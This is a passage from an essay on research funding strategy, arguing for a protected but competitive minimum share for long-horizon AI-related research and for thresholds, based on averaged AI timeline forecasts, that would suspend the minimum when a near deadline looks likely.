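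This record is more useful for finding repeated refusals than for judging a single one. Anyone who consults it in 2033 will find that there was enough time, because otherwise there would probably be no review. One such outcome is not evidence of a mistake if the funder gave it a 20% chance, and the project might have failed even with enough time. If a funder refuses the same proposal at three successive reviews because the deadline is always three years away, it should ask someone else to check the forecast before refusing a fourth time. Other warning signs are that nobody in the portfolio expects a first use more than three years away, or that reviewers rank long projects by last year's publications.

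### Whether protected money shelters weak agendas

Critics can fairly object that researchers with guaranteed funding have less reason to admit failure. Reviewers find it hard to judge a theory before it is finished, and its supporters can always say it needs more time. Some agendas will survive only because their funding is protected.

The best approach is to reserve money for long-horizon research and make projects compete for it. If one theory fails, its money should go to another long-horizon project instead of returning to the general budget. HHMI combined patience with selection in this way. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and about 28% of the remainder at the second, when it put more weight on what scientists had achieved.

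The funder also needs permission to leave the money unspent for a year or two, because a rule that forces it to spend 10% will support weak proposals when no better ones arrive. It could instead save the money or pay promising people to develop better proposals. If several years pass without a good proposal, the 10% minimum is probably too high for the number of capable researchers, and the funder should lower it at the next scheduled revision.

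### When a shorter deadline should override the minimum

Any minimum share for long-horizon work should be dropped if a distant deadline becomes unlikely enough. In the model of 100 researchers, a 10% share is better than none as long as the chance that the deadline is more than ten years away is above about 7%. For a memoryless deadline, that threshold corresponds to a median of about two years and seven months. A forecast with a 50% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 10% chance of a deadline more than ten years away would barely justify the minimum. If there were a realistic chance of handing the work to AI systems, the minimum would be justified at lower odds of a distant deadline.

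The funder should choose the threshold before it is needed and apply it to the average of several forecasts, because one team's dates can move too much in a short time. A funder who followed every change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts since April 2025 would have hired theorists and dismissed them within a year, and many would not have come back. If the average does cross the threshold, the funder should check it within weeks, since waiting for the next yearly review could use up most of the time left.

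Crossing the threshold is a reason to start no new ten-year projects, but not to cancel every existing one. Even if the median deadline is one year away, a project with two years left may be worth finishing, while one with eight years left almost certainly is not. Researchers who can quickly help with tests and monitors should switch to that work. Those who would need two years to retrain may do more good by finishing what they can and writing up the rest for AI systems or other people to continue.

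The suspension should also have an end date. For example, it could lapse after a year unless the funder renews it with a new forecast. Long-horizon work would then resume when the emergency passes or governments slow AI development. Without an end date, a temporary cut can last for as long as the deadline seems to be a year away.
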